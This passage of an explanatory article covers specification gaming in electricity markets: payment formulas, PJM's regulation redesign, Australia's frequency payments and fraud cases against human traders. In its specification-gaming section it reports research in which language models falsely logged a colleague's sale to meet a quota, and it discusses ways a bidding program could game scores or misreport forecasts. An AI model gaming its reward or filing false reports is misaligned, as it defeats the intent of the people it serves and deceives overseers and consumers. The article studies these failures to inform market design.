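# Specification gaming by learning agents in electricity and ancillary service markets

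## How grid balancing is paid for and what counts as gaming a payment rule

Grid operators, the organisations that run electricity transmission systems, have to keep supply and demand equal every second. They buy much of the help they need from power plants, batteries and large consumers, and they pay for it by formula. The formulas set a price for each megawatt on standby, a price for each megawatt-hour delivered, and a top-up for plants that would otherwise run at a loss. A formula can only approximate what an operator wants, and some sellers have found ways to collect the payment without providing the service. Machine learning researchers call this kind of behaviour specification gaming, which means scoring well on a stated reward without doing what its designer intended. Researchers now train software by trial and error to bid in electricity markets, and such software might find the loopholes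 that people have found, or new ones.

### Why supply and demand have to match

A power grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generators must always supply as much power as consumers draw, plus losses. Any imbalance changes the grid's frequency, which is the number of cycles the alternating current completes per second. NESO's *What is frequency?*, an explainer from Britain's system operator, describes how frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. This happens because large generators are heavy rotating machines. When consumers draw more power than the plants produce, the difference comes from the machines' rotational energy, so they slow down.

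Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz. NESO must routinely hold the frequency within 0.5 hertz of this and aims to stay within 0.2 hertz in normal conditions. North America uses 60 hertz. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most of the wholesale power markets in the United States, warns in a primer on those markets that failure to maintain 60 hertz can lead to the systemic failure of a grid (FERC, 2024).

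Grid operators have less time to correct imbalances as wind and solar plants, which connect through power electronics, replace machines whose rotation slows changes in frequency. *Multi-market value-stacking* (Hendrickx, Pavirani and Develder, 2026), a study of battery control in Belgium, links this loss of inertia to a need for faster response, which batteries can supply. In 2020 Britain introduced Dynamic Containment, a service whose providers respond within half a second.

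### From the day before to the last few seconds

In much of the United States, non-profit grid operators run both the transmission system and the markets. FERC says their purpose is to keep supply and demand continuously in balance, reliably and at the lowest possible cost.

Grid operators start work on each day's supply the morning before. Owners of plants and batteries submit offers for each hour, companies that supply consumers submit bids, and the operator runs a model that selects the cheapest mix the transmission lines can carry. The most expensive accepted offer sets the price, which differs by location when lines are full. According to FERC, this day-ahead market typically covers about 95 percent of consumption, and its results are financially binding. A plant that has sold 100 megawatt-hours for 6 p.m. must deliver them or pay for any shortfall.

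By six in the evening, conditions will have changed, perhaps because clouds arrived early or a plant tripped. The real-time market handles the difference, with new instructions to plants and a new price about every five minutes. Volumes are much smaller than in the day-ahead market, and prices swing more.

Five minutes is still too coarse to hold the frequency steady, so operators also buy regulation. A battery that sells regulation sets aside part of its range, say 5 megawatts up and 5 megawatts down, and the operator's automatic generation control moves its output within that range every few seconds. In Texas the interval is four seconds, according to the *Ancillary Services Handout* from ERCOT, the state's grid operator. Operating reserves replace the output of a large plant that suddenly fails. Spinning reserve, for example, comes from plants that are already running below capacity and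 can raise their output within a set time, such as ten minutes. Regulation and operating reserves are both ancillary services, the services other than bulk energy that an operator buys to keep the system stable.

Grid operators buy ancillary services at different times. PJM, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic region and part of the Midwest, runs its regulation market only in real time and its reserve markets both day-ahead and in real time, according to its *Ancillary Services*. California's operator, CAISO, buys regulation the day before and treats upward and downward regulation as separate products. According to CAISO's figures, it bought more of each, on average, than of spinning reserve in February 2026. Timing matters to a seller with a battery because a megawatt committed to one service is unavailable for another.

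European markets organise the last step differently. Market parties hold schedules and bear the cost of departing from them, while the operator buys or sells balancing energy close to real time to cover the remaining gap. Britain's control room does this through its balancing mechanism, in which it asks providers to turn up or down. In the United States, the real-time market serves most of the same function. Europe also has frequency containment reserve, a service that acts before any instruction from the operator. Each provider follows the frequency second by second and adjusts its output according to a fixed rule. The service resembles regulation in purpose but needs no central signal, so results about one do not automatically apply to the other.

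### Who pays whom

The operator is a clearing house with no financial interest in the markets it runs. Market participants cover any shortfall, so an overpayment to one battery is charged to other participants and ultimately to consumers.

Resources receive an availability payment for standing ready. If regulation clears at $12 per megawatt for an hour, a battery that has sold 5 megawatts earns a $60 availability payment, however much the signal moves it. FERC lists two other kinds of ancillary service revenue. Providers can receive a performance payment based on the speed and accuracy of their actual response, which in regulation is often calculated using mileage and a performance score. They can also be compensated when they could have earned more by selling energy instead. Providers that fail to perform when called face penalties.

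The price for delivered energy is simpler, since a meter reading can settle most disputes about it. It gets more complicated when delivery differs from the schedule. Suppose a plant sells 100 megawatt-hours a day ahead at $40 per megawatt-hour and produces only 90. If the real-time price is $70, the plant receives $4,000 and pays $700 for the missing ten, which leaves $3,300. If the real-time price is $20, it pays back only $200, so it makes $20 on each megawatt-hour it didn't produce. That isn't improper by itself, because a low real-time price should mean that the system had energy to spare.

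In Europe the imbalance price does this job. A party's payment is, in essence,

imbalance payment = (metered energy − scheduled energy) × imbalance price,

with a negative result meaning that the party pays. The Belgian operator, Elia, settles imbalances by the quarter-hour and publishes price signals every minute, so a battery owner can depart from schedule on purpose, in whichever direction the price favours. The practice goes by the name of passive balancing. When the price correctly reflects the state of the system, it helps the operator. When the price is wrong, the same behaviour pushes the grid further out of balance and still earns money.

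The make-whole payment exists because an operator sometimes needs a plant that loses money at market prices. Its basic form is

make-whole payment = max(0, offered costs − market revenue).

Suppose a plant offers to start for $5,000 and then run at $50 per megawatt-hour. The operator needs 100 megawatt-hours from it, so its offered costs come to $10,000. If the market price is $60, the plant earns $6,000 from the market and the operator adds $4,000. Each extra dollar of offered cost then brings in an extra dollar of payment, as long as the operator still selects the plant. A seller who is confident of selection therefore has a reason to offer high, and operators write detailed rules on what may count as a cost. In California, where the payment is called bid cost recovery, CAISO reported $9.73 million for November 2025 and $15.5 million for December. About 42 percent of the December total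 came from the step after the day-ahead market, when the operator commits more plants to meet its own forecast.

Several of these payments depend on quantities that are much harder for an operator to observe than energy, which it can meter. These include readiness, a plant's true costs, and what a battery would have earned in a market where it did not sell.

### Specification gaming

Machine learning researchers were concerned about rewards of this kind before the current generation of AI systems. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) reported a collection of about 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and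 colleagues attributed the fault to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which had worked correctly.

More recently, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, defined gaming as an action that scores highly on an evaluation function but that the model's developers or users did not intend. They tested language models in eight settings. In one, the model records sales on the last day of a quarter, cannot reach its quota with valid sales, and can make up the difference by logging a colleague's sale as its own. Every frontier model they tested gamed its task at least some of the time in a majority of the settings. They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the rate of gaming was 32 to 170 percent higher, in relative terms, after training.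 None of the settings involved a power market, but the results suggest that gaming is common wherever a model can score highly without doing what was intended. Many writers call the same behaviour "reward hacking", though some keep that term for exploitation during training.

Applying the definition to a market requires deciding whose intention counts. In the Lego example, the designers of the robot arm both wrote the reward and wanted the stack. In a power market, the operator writes the payment rule, but a firm with its own aims owns the bidding software. The firm may therefore welcome an action that is the opposite of what the operator intended. Here, gaming a payment rule means defeating the operator's purpose, whatever the firm thinks of the result.

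### How a program learns to bid

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step, the program receives a description of the current situation (the state), takes an action, and gets a reward and a new state. The goal is to maximize total reward over time, so a program controlling a battery may charge it at a loss at noon to sell at the evening peak. The program must also explore by sometimes taking actions it currently estimates to be worse, or it will never learn what they earn. Q-learning keeps a table of values Q(s, a), one for each action *a* in each state *s*. After every step, it moves the entry for the state and action just used a little way toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Deep methods replace the table with a neural network, which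 can handle far more states than a table could list.

Both approaches have been used in energy trading. According to *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading* (2025), Bertrand and Papavasiliou used Q-learning in 2019 to find price thresholds at which a storage owner should trade, and Boukas and colleagues extended the work to deep reinforcement learning in 2021. *Sizing of Battery Considering Renewable Energy Bidding Strategy with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines deep Q-learning with a network that retains information from earlier steps to choose a bid together with charging and discharging power.

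In the Belgian study, Hendrickx and colleagues simulated a battery with 10 megawatts of power and 20 megawatt-hours of storage, using market and frequency data from 2022. The state includes price signals, the time, the state of charge (the energy currently stored), recent battery use, and current and upcoming reserve commitments. Every minute, the program charges the battery, discharges it or does nothing. Its reward is the revenue from imbalance trading minus penalties for approaching or breaching the limits on stored energy, exceeding a daily budget of charging cycles, and triggering a safety override.

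A separate optimisation chose the reserve bids with hindsight, and the learning program traded with whatever capacity was left. Together they earned €3.06 million over the simulated year, against €2.84 million for the best constant reserve bid. Hendrickx and colleagues report that the battery kept to the reserve rules throughout. Because the bids were chosen with hindsight, the gain over the constant bid is an upper bound on what varying the bids could bring. The study is still a useful baseline, since it shows a learning program making money without any sign of a loophole.

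### Two specifications that can fail

The operator wants a stable grid at low cost, and the payment rules are meant to reward firms for helping to provide it. A firm's bidding program maximises a number meant to represent the firm's profit under those rules. That number can differ from the firm's actual profit, and the rules can reward bids that don't serve the operator's aim.

Suppose first that the program's reward matches the firm's true profit, but the payment rule has a flaw. The program then does what the firm asked, and the better it learns, the more likely it is to find the flaw. Krakovna and colleagues argue that correct specification matters more as learning algorithms in general improve, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss. The firm has no financial reason to complain, and the operator or the regulator has to fix the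 rule.

A firm can also give its learning program a faulty reward when the payment rule is sound. Belgian rules require a battery that sells frequency containment reserve to keep enough stored energy and enough spare capacity for 25 minutes of full activation in either direction. For 5 megawatts of reserve in a 20 megawatt-hour battery, this means staying between roughly 2.1 and 17.9 megawatt-hours. A provider that breaks the limits risks penalties, suspension or exclusion from the market. Exclusion is a rare and very large loss, but the program collects its reward minute by minute, so the firm has to represent that risk with a penalty term in the reward and choose its size. If the term is too small, the program will drain the battery whenever prices are high enough. The program then earns a high reward, but the grid loses its reserve and the firm may lose its right to sell. In addition to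 the penalty, the design by Hendrickx and colleagues blocks actions likely to breach the limits and corrects the battery's output if a breach occurs anyway.

A flawed payment rule and a flawed training reward can look the same from the control room, because in both cases a battery is paid for a service it did not provide. A firm can profit from a flawed payment rule for years, but a flawed training reward tends to lose the firm money once penalties arrive, so the firm will usually want to fix it.

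### Four kinds of conduct

Discussions of gaming often fail to distinguish between four kinds of conduct that can each raise a seller's income at the expense of consumers. The examples in this table are invented.

| Conduct | Example | Normally lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a rule with truthful bids | A plant with accurate start-up costs on file offers only for the morning and evening peaks, so that the operator pays for two starts where one long run would have cost less. | Yes, though the boundary is disputed |
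| False reporting | A firm reports its empty battery as full and collects the price for being available. | No |
| One firm's market power | The only plant inside a congested city area doubles its offer, because the operator has no other plant to call. | Yes, within the market's limits on offers; withholding supply to raise prices may not be |
| Tacit collusion | Two battery owners who never communicate both offer reserve at $30 when $10 would cover their costs, because each expects a price cut to start a price war. | Yes, in the absence of an agreement |

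The dispute over truthful bids comes from different definitions of "gaming". FERC uses the word for conduct that circumvents market rules or takes unfair advantage of them "in a deceptive manner" and harms the market. In FERC's view, an offer with no false numbers can still mislead if it looks like an ordinary commercial offer but its real purpose is to trigger a payment. A seller with accurate figures may therefore still face a manipulation case, whose outcome depends on fraud and the seller's state of mind. The machine learning definition requires neither fraud nor a particular state of mind. It includes a program that finds a profitable pattern of bids by chance, with no representation of the rule's purpose, and plenty of conduct that no regulator would pursue.

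It covers lying too, if lying scores well. The language model that logged a colleague's sale had gamed its specification by making a false report, and a battery program with control over its own status messages could do the same. The law is much clearer here than for truthful bids: FERC's anti-manipulation rule prohibits untrue statements of material fact that a seller makes knowingly or recklessly in connection with a transaction under its jurisdiction. (FERC's primer uses "false reporting" more narrowly, for fictitious information sent to the publishers of price indexes. The term here includes false statements to an operator.)

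A seller with market power can raise prices without exploiting a loophole, even when the price formula works exactly as its designers planned. US regulation deals with this mostly in advance. FERC lets a firm sell at market prices only after the firm has shown that it lacks market power or has adequately mitigated it, and operators can limit the offers of a plant that a transmission bottleneck has made indispensable. Withholding, however, is when an owner shuts a plant, or prices it out of the market, so that the rest of its fleet earns more. FERC describes this as one of the oldest forms of commodities manipulation.

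Tacit collusion is usually legal, however much consumers pay, because competition law is aimed at agreements between rivals and tacit collusion involves no agreement.

The training environment, which Krakovna and colleagues count as part of the specification, limits which behaviours on this list a program can learn. The program controlling the Belgian battery trained on recorded prices, which its actions could not change. Such a program could learn to exploit a flaw in the settlement formula, provided that the simulator reproduces the flaw. It could not learn to exercise market power, because it could not affect prices, or to collude, because it had no rivals in training. It also could not learn false reporting, because its only actions were to charge, discharge and wait.

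## Paying for performance: what the regulation formulas reward

Until 2011, most grid operators in the United States paid for regulation as if every megawatt were equally useful. PJM and the operators in California, New York and the Midwest paid each seller for the capacity it set aside and for its net energy, meaning its upward movements minus its downward ones. FERC's *Frequency Regulation Compensation in the Organized Wholesale Power Markets* (2011), known as Order No. 755, gives an example of how this treated fast resources. Over five minutes, an operator tells a fast resource to go up 5 megawatts, down 3, up 1, down 10 and up 9. It tells a slow resource to go up 3 and down 1, because the slow one could not do more in that time. Both finish 2 megawatts above where they began, so both receive the same payment for their movement, although the fast one has moved 28 megawatts in total and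 the slow one only 4.

According to FERC, a plant that ramps too slowly can also work against the system, forcing the operator to buy more regulation to compensate. Some operators had partial remedies. The New England operator already paid for total movement, and New York's reduced payments for inaccuracy, so a seller that spent a tenth of its time outside the acceptable range received 90 percent of its payment.

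FERC found the existing practices unjust and unduly discriminatory, and on 20 October 2011 it ordered operators to pay in two parts. The capacity payment had to include the marginal seller's opportunity cost, which is what that seller gave up by not selling energy. The performance payment had to reflect how much a resource moved up and down while accurately following the operator's signal. All sellers in the same period would receive the same performance price, which had to be based on their bids. FERC left the exact formula to each operator.

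FERC also had to decide what counted as performance. Its proposal asked whether operators should pay for corrections to the area control error (ACE), a measure of how far an operator's system is out of balance. This would have tied payment more closely to the result operators want. Most commenters who addressed accuracy preferred to measure it against the operator's signal, and FERC agreed, reasoning that paying for ACE corrections would give sellers an incentive to second-guess the signal. The rule therefore pays sellers for following the signal, which helps the grid only when the operator sends the right instructions.

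### PJM's two-part formula

PJM turned the order into a calculation that it repeats every five minutes. PJM's *Regulation Accounting* (2021) sets it out as follows, with prices per megawatt for a full hour:

capability credit = megawatts × performance score × capability price ÷ 12

performance credit = megawatts × performance score × mileage ratio × performance price ÷ 12

The megawatts are the amount of regulation PJM has assigned to the resource. Mileage is the total distance the signal moves, up and down. At the time, PJM sent two signals: RegA for conventional plants, and the faster-moving RegD for batteries and other quick resources. The mileage ratio for a RegD resource was RegD's hourly mileage divided by RegA's, and for a RegA resource it was always 1.

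In a hypothetical hour, the capability price is $12 and the performance price is $1.50. A battery and a conventional plant each sell 10 megawatts.

| | Battery on RegD | Plant on RegA |
|---|---|---|
| Performance score | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Mileage ratio | 3 | 1 |
| Capability credit | $114.00 | $84.00 |
| Performance credit | $42.75 | $10.50 |
| Total for the hour | $156.75 | $94.50 |

A flat capacity payment of $12 would have given each of them $120. The two-part formula moves money from the plant to the battery, as FERC intended. Nearly half of the $62.25 gap comes from the capability credit, because PJM multiplies that by the score as well.

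Until October 2025 the score was an average of three components. Accuracy measured how well the resource's output correlated with the signal, delay measured how far it lagged behind, and precision measured the size of the remaining error. In outline,

precision = 1 − (average gap between response and signal ÷ average size of the signal).

A correlation shows whether two curves have the same shape, regardless of their relative size, so a plant that moved in the right pattern but not far enough could still score well on accuracy.

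### Why PJM counts the movement it asked for

PJM's formula counts the movement PJM requested as mileage, and a resource's actual movement affects its payment only through the score. If an operator instead paid for every megawatt of actual movement, a battery could increase its pay by moving when it wasn't asked to. A 10 megawatt battery that switched between full charge and full discharge every ten seconds would move 20 megawatts with each switch, or 7,200 megawatts in an hour. The fast resource in FERC's example would move 336 megawatts if it continued at the same pace for an hour. The battery would earn about 21 times as much for movement while making the grid harder to control, and its only costs would be the energy lost in each cycle and some wear on the cells.

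Such a rule would have the same fault as the reward for the robot arm that flipped its block. Under PJM's formula, the swinging battery would earn no extra mileage, and its score would fall sharply because its output would be unrelated to the signal. It could raise the requested mileage only by disturbing the system enough to change the signal, which is hard for one battery in a system the size of PJM's.

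### What a seller can still do to a score

Suppose a battery follows PJM's signal immediately and in perfect proportion, but moves only half as far as asked. It scores 1 on both accuracy and delay, because the response has the right shape and arrives on time. It scores 0.5 on precision, because the average error is half the average signal. The three components average 0.83, so the battery loses 17 percent of its pay but avoids half of the movement, and therefore much of the wear. A program trained on this payment, with wear as a cost, could learn this trade-off by trial and error. PJM has some protection, because it also uses past scores to select resources, and a low score makes a resource look more expensive per useful megawatt. If PJM scored on precision alone, the battery would lose half its pay.

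Sellers can also raise their scores by choosing when to sell. A score covers only the intervals when a resource takes part, so an owner who offers a battery when it is half full and withholds it when it is nearly empty will have a better average than the owner of an identical battery who sells around the clock. This is often sensible, because a nearly empty battery may be unable to follow the regulation signal. The same freedom lets a seller leave when delivery becomes costly, a choice central to the enforcement cases involving Californian batteries.

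The old mileage ratio gave RegD sellers another reason to be selective. If a system is badly short of power, the operator may hold the slow RegA signal at its upper limit for most of an hour. The signal then barely moves, so it has almost no mileage. With a RegD mileage of 15 and a RegA mileage of 0.5, the ratio is 30, and the performance credit of the battery in the table rises from $42.75 to $427.50. The battery may have done no extra work, because the whole increase can come from lower RegA mileage. When RegA mileage was exactly zero, the rules used 0.1 instead to avoid dividing by zero, but the resulting ratio could still be very large.

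Delivering just enough to get paid is less attractive. Under the accounting manual that PJM (2026) put into effect in July, a resource that scores below 0.25 in a five-minute interval receives nothing for that interval. At the prices above and a mileage ratio of 1, a 10 megawatt resource would earn $35.10 in an hour at a score of 0.26 and nothing at 0.24. Above the threshold, each additional hundredth adds $1.35 an hour, so the seller has a reason to stop there only if improving performance costs more than that.

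In the largest failure in PJM's regulation market, resources could follow their signal almost perfectly and still do little to help control the grid. The tactics described above do not help explain this failure.

### A fast signal with a faulty exchange rate

PJM had good reason to use two signals. Its *Regulation Pay for Performance Manual Language* (2011) assigned RegA to traditional resources and RegD to faster ones, with a new value for each every two seconds. Under the old arrangement, according to IEEE Electrification Magazine (2015), traditional plants often could not reverse direction quickly enough and were "fighting" the signal. Giving more of the sharp movements to fast resources put less stress on the traditional plants. In one hour covered in the magazine, RegD had 2.67 times the mileage of RegA. PJM was also able to buy fewer megawatts of regulation after it introduced pay for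 performance in 2012.

With two kinds of regulation in one market, PJM needed an exchange rate between them. Olaleye (2025), in *Regulation Redesign Phase 1 Production Update*, a presentation by a PJM engineer, gives the conversion in use until October 2025:

effective megawatts = actual megawatts × performance score × benefit factor.

The benefit factor ranged from 0.1 to 2.9. It was high for the first fast megawatts PJM bought, because they could spare slow plants many abrupt changes in output, and it fell as PJM bought more. The battery from the table counted as 27.55 effective megawatts at a factor of 2.9 and as less than one at 0.1.

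PJM used the benefit factor to decide what to buy, but the credit formula left it out and used the mileage ratio instead. The effect is easy to see if the prices in the example stay the same:

| | Effective megawatts | Credit for the hour | Credit per effective megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, benefit factor 2.9 | 27.55 | $156.75 | $5.69 |
| Battery, benefit factor 0.1 | 0.95 | $156.75 | $165.00 |
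| Plant on RegA | 7.00 | $94.50 | $13.50 |

The battery earns the same credit whether PJM regards it as very useful or almost useless. Compared with the plant, it is underpaid when it is very useful and far overpaid when it is almost useless. An owner deciding whether to add another RegD battery would look at the $156.75 and have no reason to care how many effective megawatts the battery contributed.

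PJM's market monitor, the independent firm Monitoring Analytics, objected to this design for years. In *Regulation Market Review*, Haas (2015) set out the monitor's conditions for an efficient market with two products: an accurate exchange rate between them, a single price for both, and equivalent units throughout when the operator defines, buys and pays for them. Haas argued that PJM had defined the benefit factor incorrectly, which misvalued RegD as a substitute for RegA, and had also applied it incorrectly when selecting resources, which undercounted RegD's contribution. Undercounting RegD would tend to make PJM buy more of it. *PJM Market Monitor*, a trade press report from RTO Insider, says the monitor concluded that PJM was buying too much RegD, to the detriment of regulation and reliability.

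Too much fast regulation can harm reliability because of how PJM accommodated batteries. A battery can't discharge indefinitely, so PJM designed the RegD signal to be roughly energy-neutral, with upward and downward energy cancelling out over a short period. Real imbalances can last longer than that. If the system is 300 megawatts short for forty minutes, RegD resources help at first by discharging. The signal then makes them recharge while the system is still short, so slower plants have to cover both the original shortage and the charging. A battery that follows the signal exactly earns a high score and is credited with mileage in both directions.

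Storage owners could reasonably reply that they had built equipment to follow PJM's signal and had followed it well. According to Olaleye, storage on RegD had an average historical score of 93 percent in September 2025, the last month of the old design. A neutral signal also suited small batteries, so abandoning it would reduce the value of investments made under the earlier rules. Storage companies had argued during the FERC rulemaking that movement imposes costs, including wear and a shorter cycle life. RTO Insider predicted in *PJM Regulation Rule Endorsed Despite Criticism* that one later rule change would dismay them.

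RegD still counts as gaming under the definition used here, because sellers collected payments that defeated the operator's purpose, but it involved no deception. People decided to build the batteries and sell RegD, and ordinary control software followed the signal. No learning algorithm was needed to find the flaw, because PJM's own instructions produced the unhelpful behaviour. Closer monitoring of performance would not have exposed the problem, since the performance scores were good.

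### The move to a single signal

FERC approved PJM's replacement on 14 June 2024, according to PJM's *Regulation Redesign Phase 2* (2026), and the first phase took effect on 1 October 2025. PJM merged RegA and RegD into one signal, dropped the accuracy and delay components of the score, and began to commit resources for half an hour at a time. It also removed the benefit factor, so effective megawatts are now simply actual megawatts multiplied by the score. PJM's *Executive Summary Manual Changes* (2025) renamed the performance price the mileage price and changed the ratio to

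mileage ratio = requested mileage in this five-minute interval ÷ historical requested mileage.

The denominator is a rolling 30-day average, so one quiet hour can't sharply raise the ratio. Every resource has the same ratio in a given interval. If the ratio is 1 and prices are as before, the battery with a score of 0.95 earns $128.25 and the plant earns $94.50. Both receive $13.50 per effective megawatt, which meets Haas's condition that PJM should buy and pay in the same units. A seller can still prefer volatile hours, but its resource now has to move more to earn the extra pay.

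Olaleye reported that PJM's design worked as intended in its first month, that utilisation of regulation averaged more than 99 percent, and that scores had not deteriorated under a stricter test. Storage scores rose from 93 to 94 percent, although steam plants' scores fell from 82 to 79. Modo Energy's *PJM’s Regulation redesign in October 2025* (2025), an analysis for the battery industry, listed energy neutrality and over-procurement among the old market's long-standing problems and described a "massive opportunity" in the early data.

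The monitor was more critical of the new score. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), presented in January, pointed out that the calculation now divides the error by the resource's assigned regulation, which favours larger units. A 1 megawatt error is 20 percent of a 5 megawatt assignment but only 2 percent of a 50 megawatt one. The share of regulation from steam plants with a precision score above 90 percent rose from 13.7 percent before the change to 54.8 percent from October to December. Old steam plants are unlikely to have become that much more precise in such a short time, so the new formula and the new signal probably account for much of the improvement.

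At 5:50 p.m. on 3 October 2025, regulation in PJM cleared at $33,897 per megawatt-hour, partly because of a software error. PJM's selection program treated a plant that had used its ramping ability for regulation as unable to do so again in the next half hour. Coal and gas plants repeatedly dropped out after a single interval, and the loss of supply inflated prices. PJM installed a fix on 23 October. According to Monitoring Analytics, daily prices averaged $166 up to that date and $77 for the rest of the month.

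The spikes did not end there, because the price itself has a weakness. It now includes more of the marginal resource's opportunity cost, which Olaleye calculates as

opportunity cost per megawatt = (price gap × megawatts moved) ÷ (score × regulation megawatts).

The price gap is what a plant loses on each megawatt-hour of energy it gives up. Suppose a large plant has to reduce its output by 30 megawatts to get into position for regulation, losing $100 on each, and PJM then takes only half a megawatt of regulation from it. With a score of 0.8, the cost is $7,500 per megawatt. If that plant is marginal, every other seller receives that price too.

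In April, Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) warned that the risk of disproportionate spikes continued and traced it to several interacting causes. Some plants had a higher maximum output for energy than for regulation, which increased the distance they had to move. Some had submitted faster ramp rates than they achieved, which inflated estimates of the energy sales they had lost. The monitor proposed using actual ramp rates and treating the two maximums as equal. It presented these problems as flaws in the calculation and accused no seller of exploiting them. But sellers submit these figures, and if one plant's figures raised the price, an owner with several plants could gain on all of them. Knowingly submitting a false ramp rate would be false reporting, but a regulation maximum that was true but conveniently low would be harder to classify.

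The redesign has so far coincided with much higher costs. PJM's customers paid $67 million for regulation in the first quarter of 2025 and $217 million in the first quarter of 2026. The 2026 figure was only 0.7 percent of the total cost of wholesale power, and the redesign does not account for all of the increase. Energy costs rose by 78.5 percent over the same period, and higher energy prices raise the opportunity cost of regulation. The monitor had also expected regulation prices to rise because they would include more of that opportunity cost, and PJM would cover less of it through top-ups to individual sellers. Even so, PJM (2026) noted in an August operations report that regulation costs had generally tracked energy prices before the first phase but had risen since.

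The second phase went live on 1 December 2026 (PJM Inside Lines, *Regulation Redesign Enters Final Phase*, 2026). It splits regulation into RegUp, for when demand exceeds generation, and RegDown, for when generation exceeds demand, each with its own price and score. A nearly full battery can now sell RegUp without promising to charge, which handles storage limits more directly than an energy-neutral signal did. The split also gives sellers more combinations of offers to try, and it is too early to know whether any will be profitable without helping the grid.

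### Paying for the effect on frequency in Australia

Australia has adopted something close to the approach FERC rejected. Since 8 June 2025, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) has paid or charged units in the National Electricity Market, which covers the country's east and south, according to their effect on the system's frequency. AEMO (2025) describes these Frequency Performance Payments, which replaced "Causer Pays", as a zero-sum system in which units that harm the frequency pay units that help it. AEMO still buys regulation separately. The payments mainly reward primary frequency response, which, like Europe's frequency containment reserve, needs no central signal.

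In outline, AEMO compares a unit's output with the path it expected the unit to follow, and multiplies the difference by a measure of what the frequency required at that moment:

performance = sum of (frequency need × deviation from expected output).

The frequency need is positive when the frequency is too low and negative when it is too high. A battery that produces 4 megawatts more than expected during a shortfall therefore gains, while a solar farm that produces 4 megawatts less loses by the same measure. If the frequency is too high, the signs reverse. As AEMO's *Settlements guide to ancillary services and frequency performance payments* (2025) explains, the operator calculates a contribution factor for each eligible unit in every trading interval, which lasts five minutes. The money then depends on that factor:

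payment = contribution factor × regulation price × corrective response needed.

A negative contribution factor produces a charge.

Swinging back and forth would earn nothing under this formula, because the harmful half of each swing would cancel the helpful half. A RegD-style failure is also less likely, because a battery that charges during a shortage loses money even if it is following instructions. FERC's concern about second-guessing matters less for a unit that responds only to frequency, since it has no operator's signal to disobey. The concern could still apply to a battery that also sells regulation, if the operator's signal and the local frequency called for opposite responses.

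Early results followed the pattern the trial had suggested. *Frequency Performance Payments 44 days in* (2025), from the Australian market analysis site WattClarity, reported that batteries had been the clearest winners in the trial and that the ten most exposed units had all been wind or solar. WattClarity's *Frequency performance payments 44 days in, part 2* compared each unit's results with its energy revenue after 44 days with real money. Solar units were generally at the paying end, followed by wind and then thermal plants. Batteries came out ahead, and two hydro units, Cethana and John Butters, also did well. One battery, at Latrobe Valley, ranked among the wind farms, though WattClarity expected its relative performance to change. Gains by batteries are not in themselves a sign of gaming, since the scheme set out to reward fast and controllable equipment.

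The expected path is more likely to be the weak point. A unit's performance depends on both its output and the output AEMO expected, so an owner who can influence the expectation can improve the result without changing what the unit does for the grid. Suppose a wind farm supplies its own short-term forecast and AEMO uses it to set the path. If the owner expects the frequency to be low, a forecast 5 megawatts below its honest estimate would make ordinary output look like 5 megawatts of help. The same forecast would cost the owner money if the frequency turned out high, so the owner would need some ability to predict the frequency, which a program trained on past data might acquire. This would be a form of false reporting, but it differs from the problem that has led to court action in Australia, where sellers took payment for services they did not deliver. PJM's formula has no expected path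 of this kind to distort, because PJM scores each resource against a signal that PJM itself sets.

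## Enforcement cases against human traders in the United States

Regulators in the United States have accused some traders of fraud for collecting payments in ways that the operator never intended. Their orders describe the flaw in the payment rules, the bids that exploited it and the money those bids earned, but cover only the traders whom regulators caught. People devised all the schemes below without learning algorithms, though some used ordinary software.

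### Reserves with nothing behind them

During the power crisis of 2000 and 2001, California's grid operator bought ancillary services a day ahead and again an hour ahead. Traders at Enron, an energy company, sold reserves in the first market without having a plant to supply them, then bought the obligation back in the second when the price had fallen. For example, a trader who sold 100 megawatts of reserve at $50 per megawatt and bought it back at $20 would earn $3,000 for the hour. The operator required sellers to name the source of each reserve, so the scheme also involved false reporting. In a related practice, sellers committed real capacity as reserve and then sold the energy from it, so the operator could not call on that capacity when needed.

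In its final report on the crisis, published in March 2003, FERC's staff concluded that many of the schemes used by Enron and other companies had violated anti-gaming provisions in the California markets' rules, but that the root causes were a shortage of supply and a badly flawed market design. Two decades later, the cases about Californian batteries again involved complaints that a seller took money for reserves it could not deliver.

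Enron and others argued that a regulator could punish only conduct that the rules listed. FERC replied in 2004 that this would limit it to pursuing "last year's misconduct". In 2005, Congress gave FERC broad authority over market manipulation, and FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), which settled its case against JP Morgan, relied on that breadth.

### JP Morgan's unprofitable plants

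JP Morgan acquired the rights to several gas-fired plants in southern California when it bought Bear Stearns in 2008. The plants dated from the 1950s and 1960s and usually cost more to run than the day-ahead market price, which averaged $30 to $35 per megawatt-hour. JP Morgan still owed about $170 million a year in rent for them. Most of the plants would return to its control from 2011, so it rented two similar units at Huntington Beach from January 2010, partly to gain experience. CAISO rarely called on these two units, and they lost money for eight months.

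In September 2010 JP Morgan's traders changed their bids. A plant in California submitted two kinds of price. The first was a single hourly sum for running at its minimum level, which CAISO allowed to be as high as twice the plant's estimated cost. For one Huntington Beach unit, JP Morgan asked for the maximum, $8,199 an hour for 91 megawatts, or about $90 per megawatt-hour. The second was a price for each megawatt-hour above the minimum. For the unit's output between 91 and about 225 megawatts, JP Morgan bid −$30, the lowest price allowed, so it was offering to pay CAISO to take the energy.

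The second price made the whole package attractive. At full output, the offer came to $8,199 minus $30 for each of the 134 additional megawatts, or $4,179 an hour. This was less than $19 per megawatt-hour, well below the usual market price, so CAISO's software selected the plant. JP Morgan didn't have to pay $30 for each additional megawatt-hour, because CAISO paid all selected sellers the market price.

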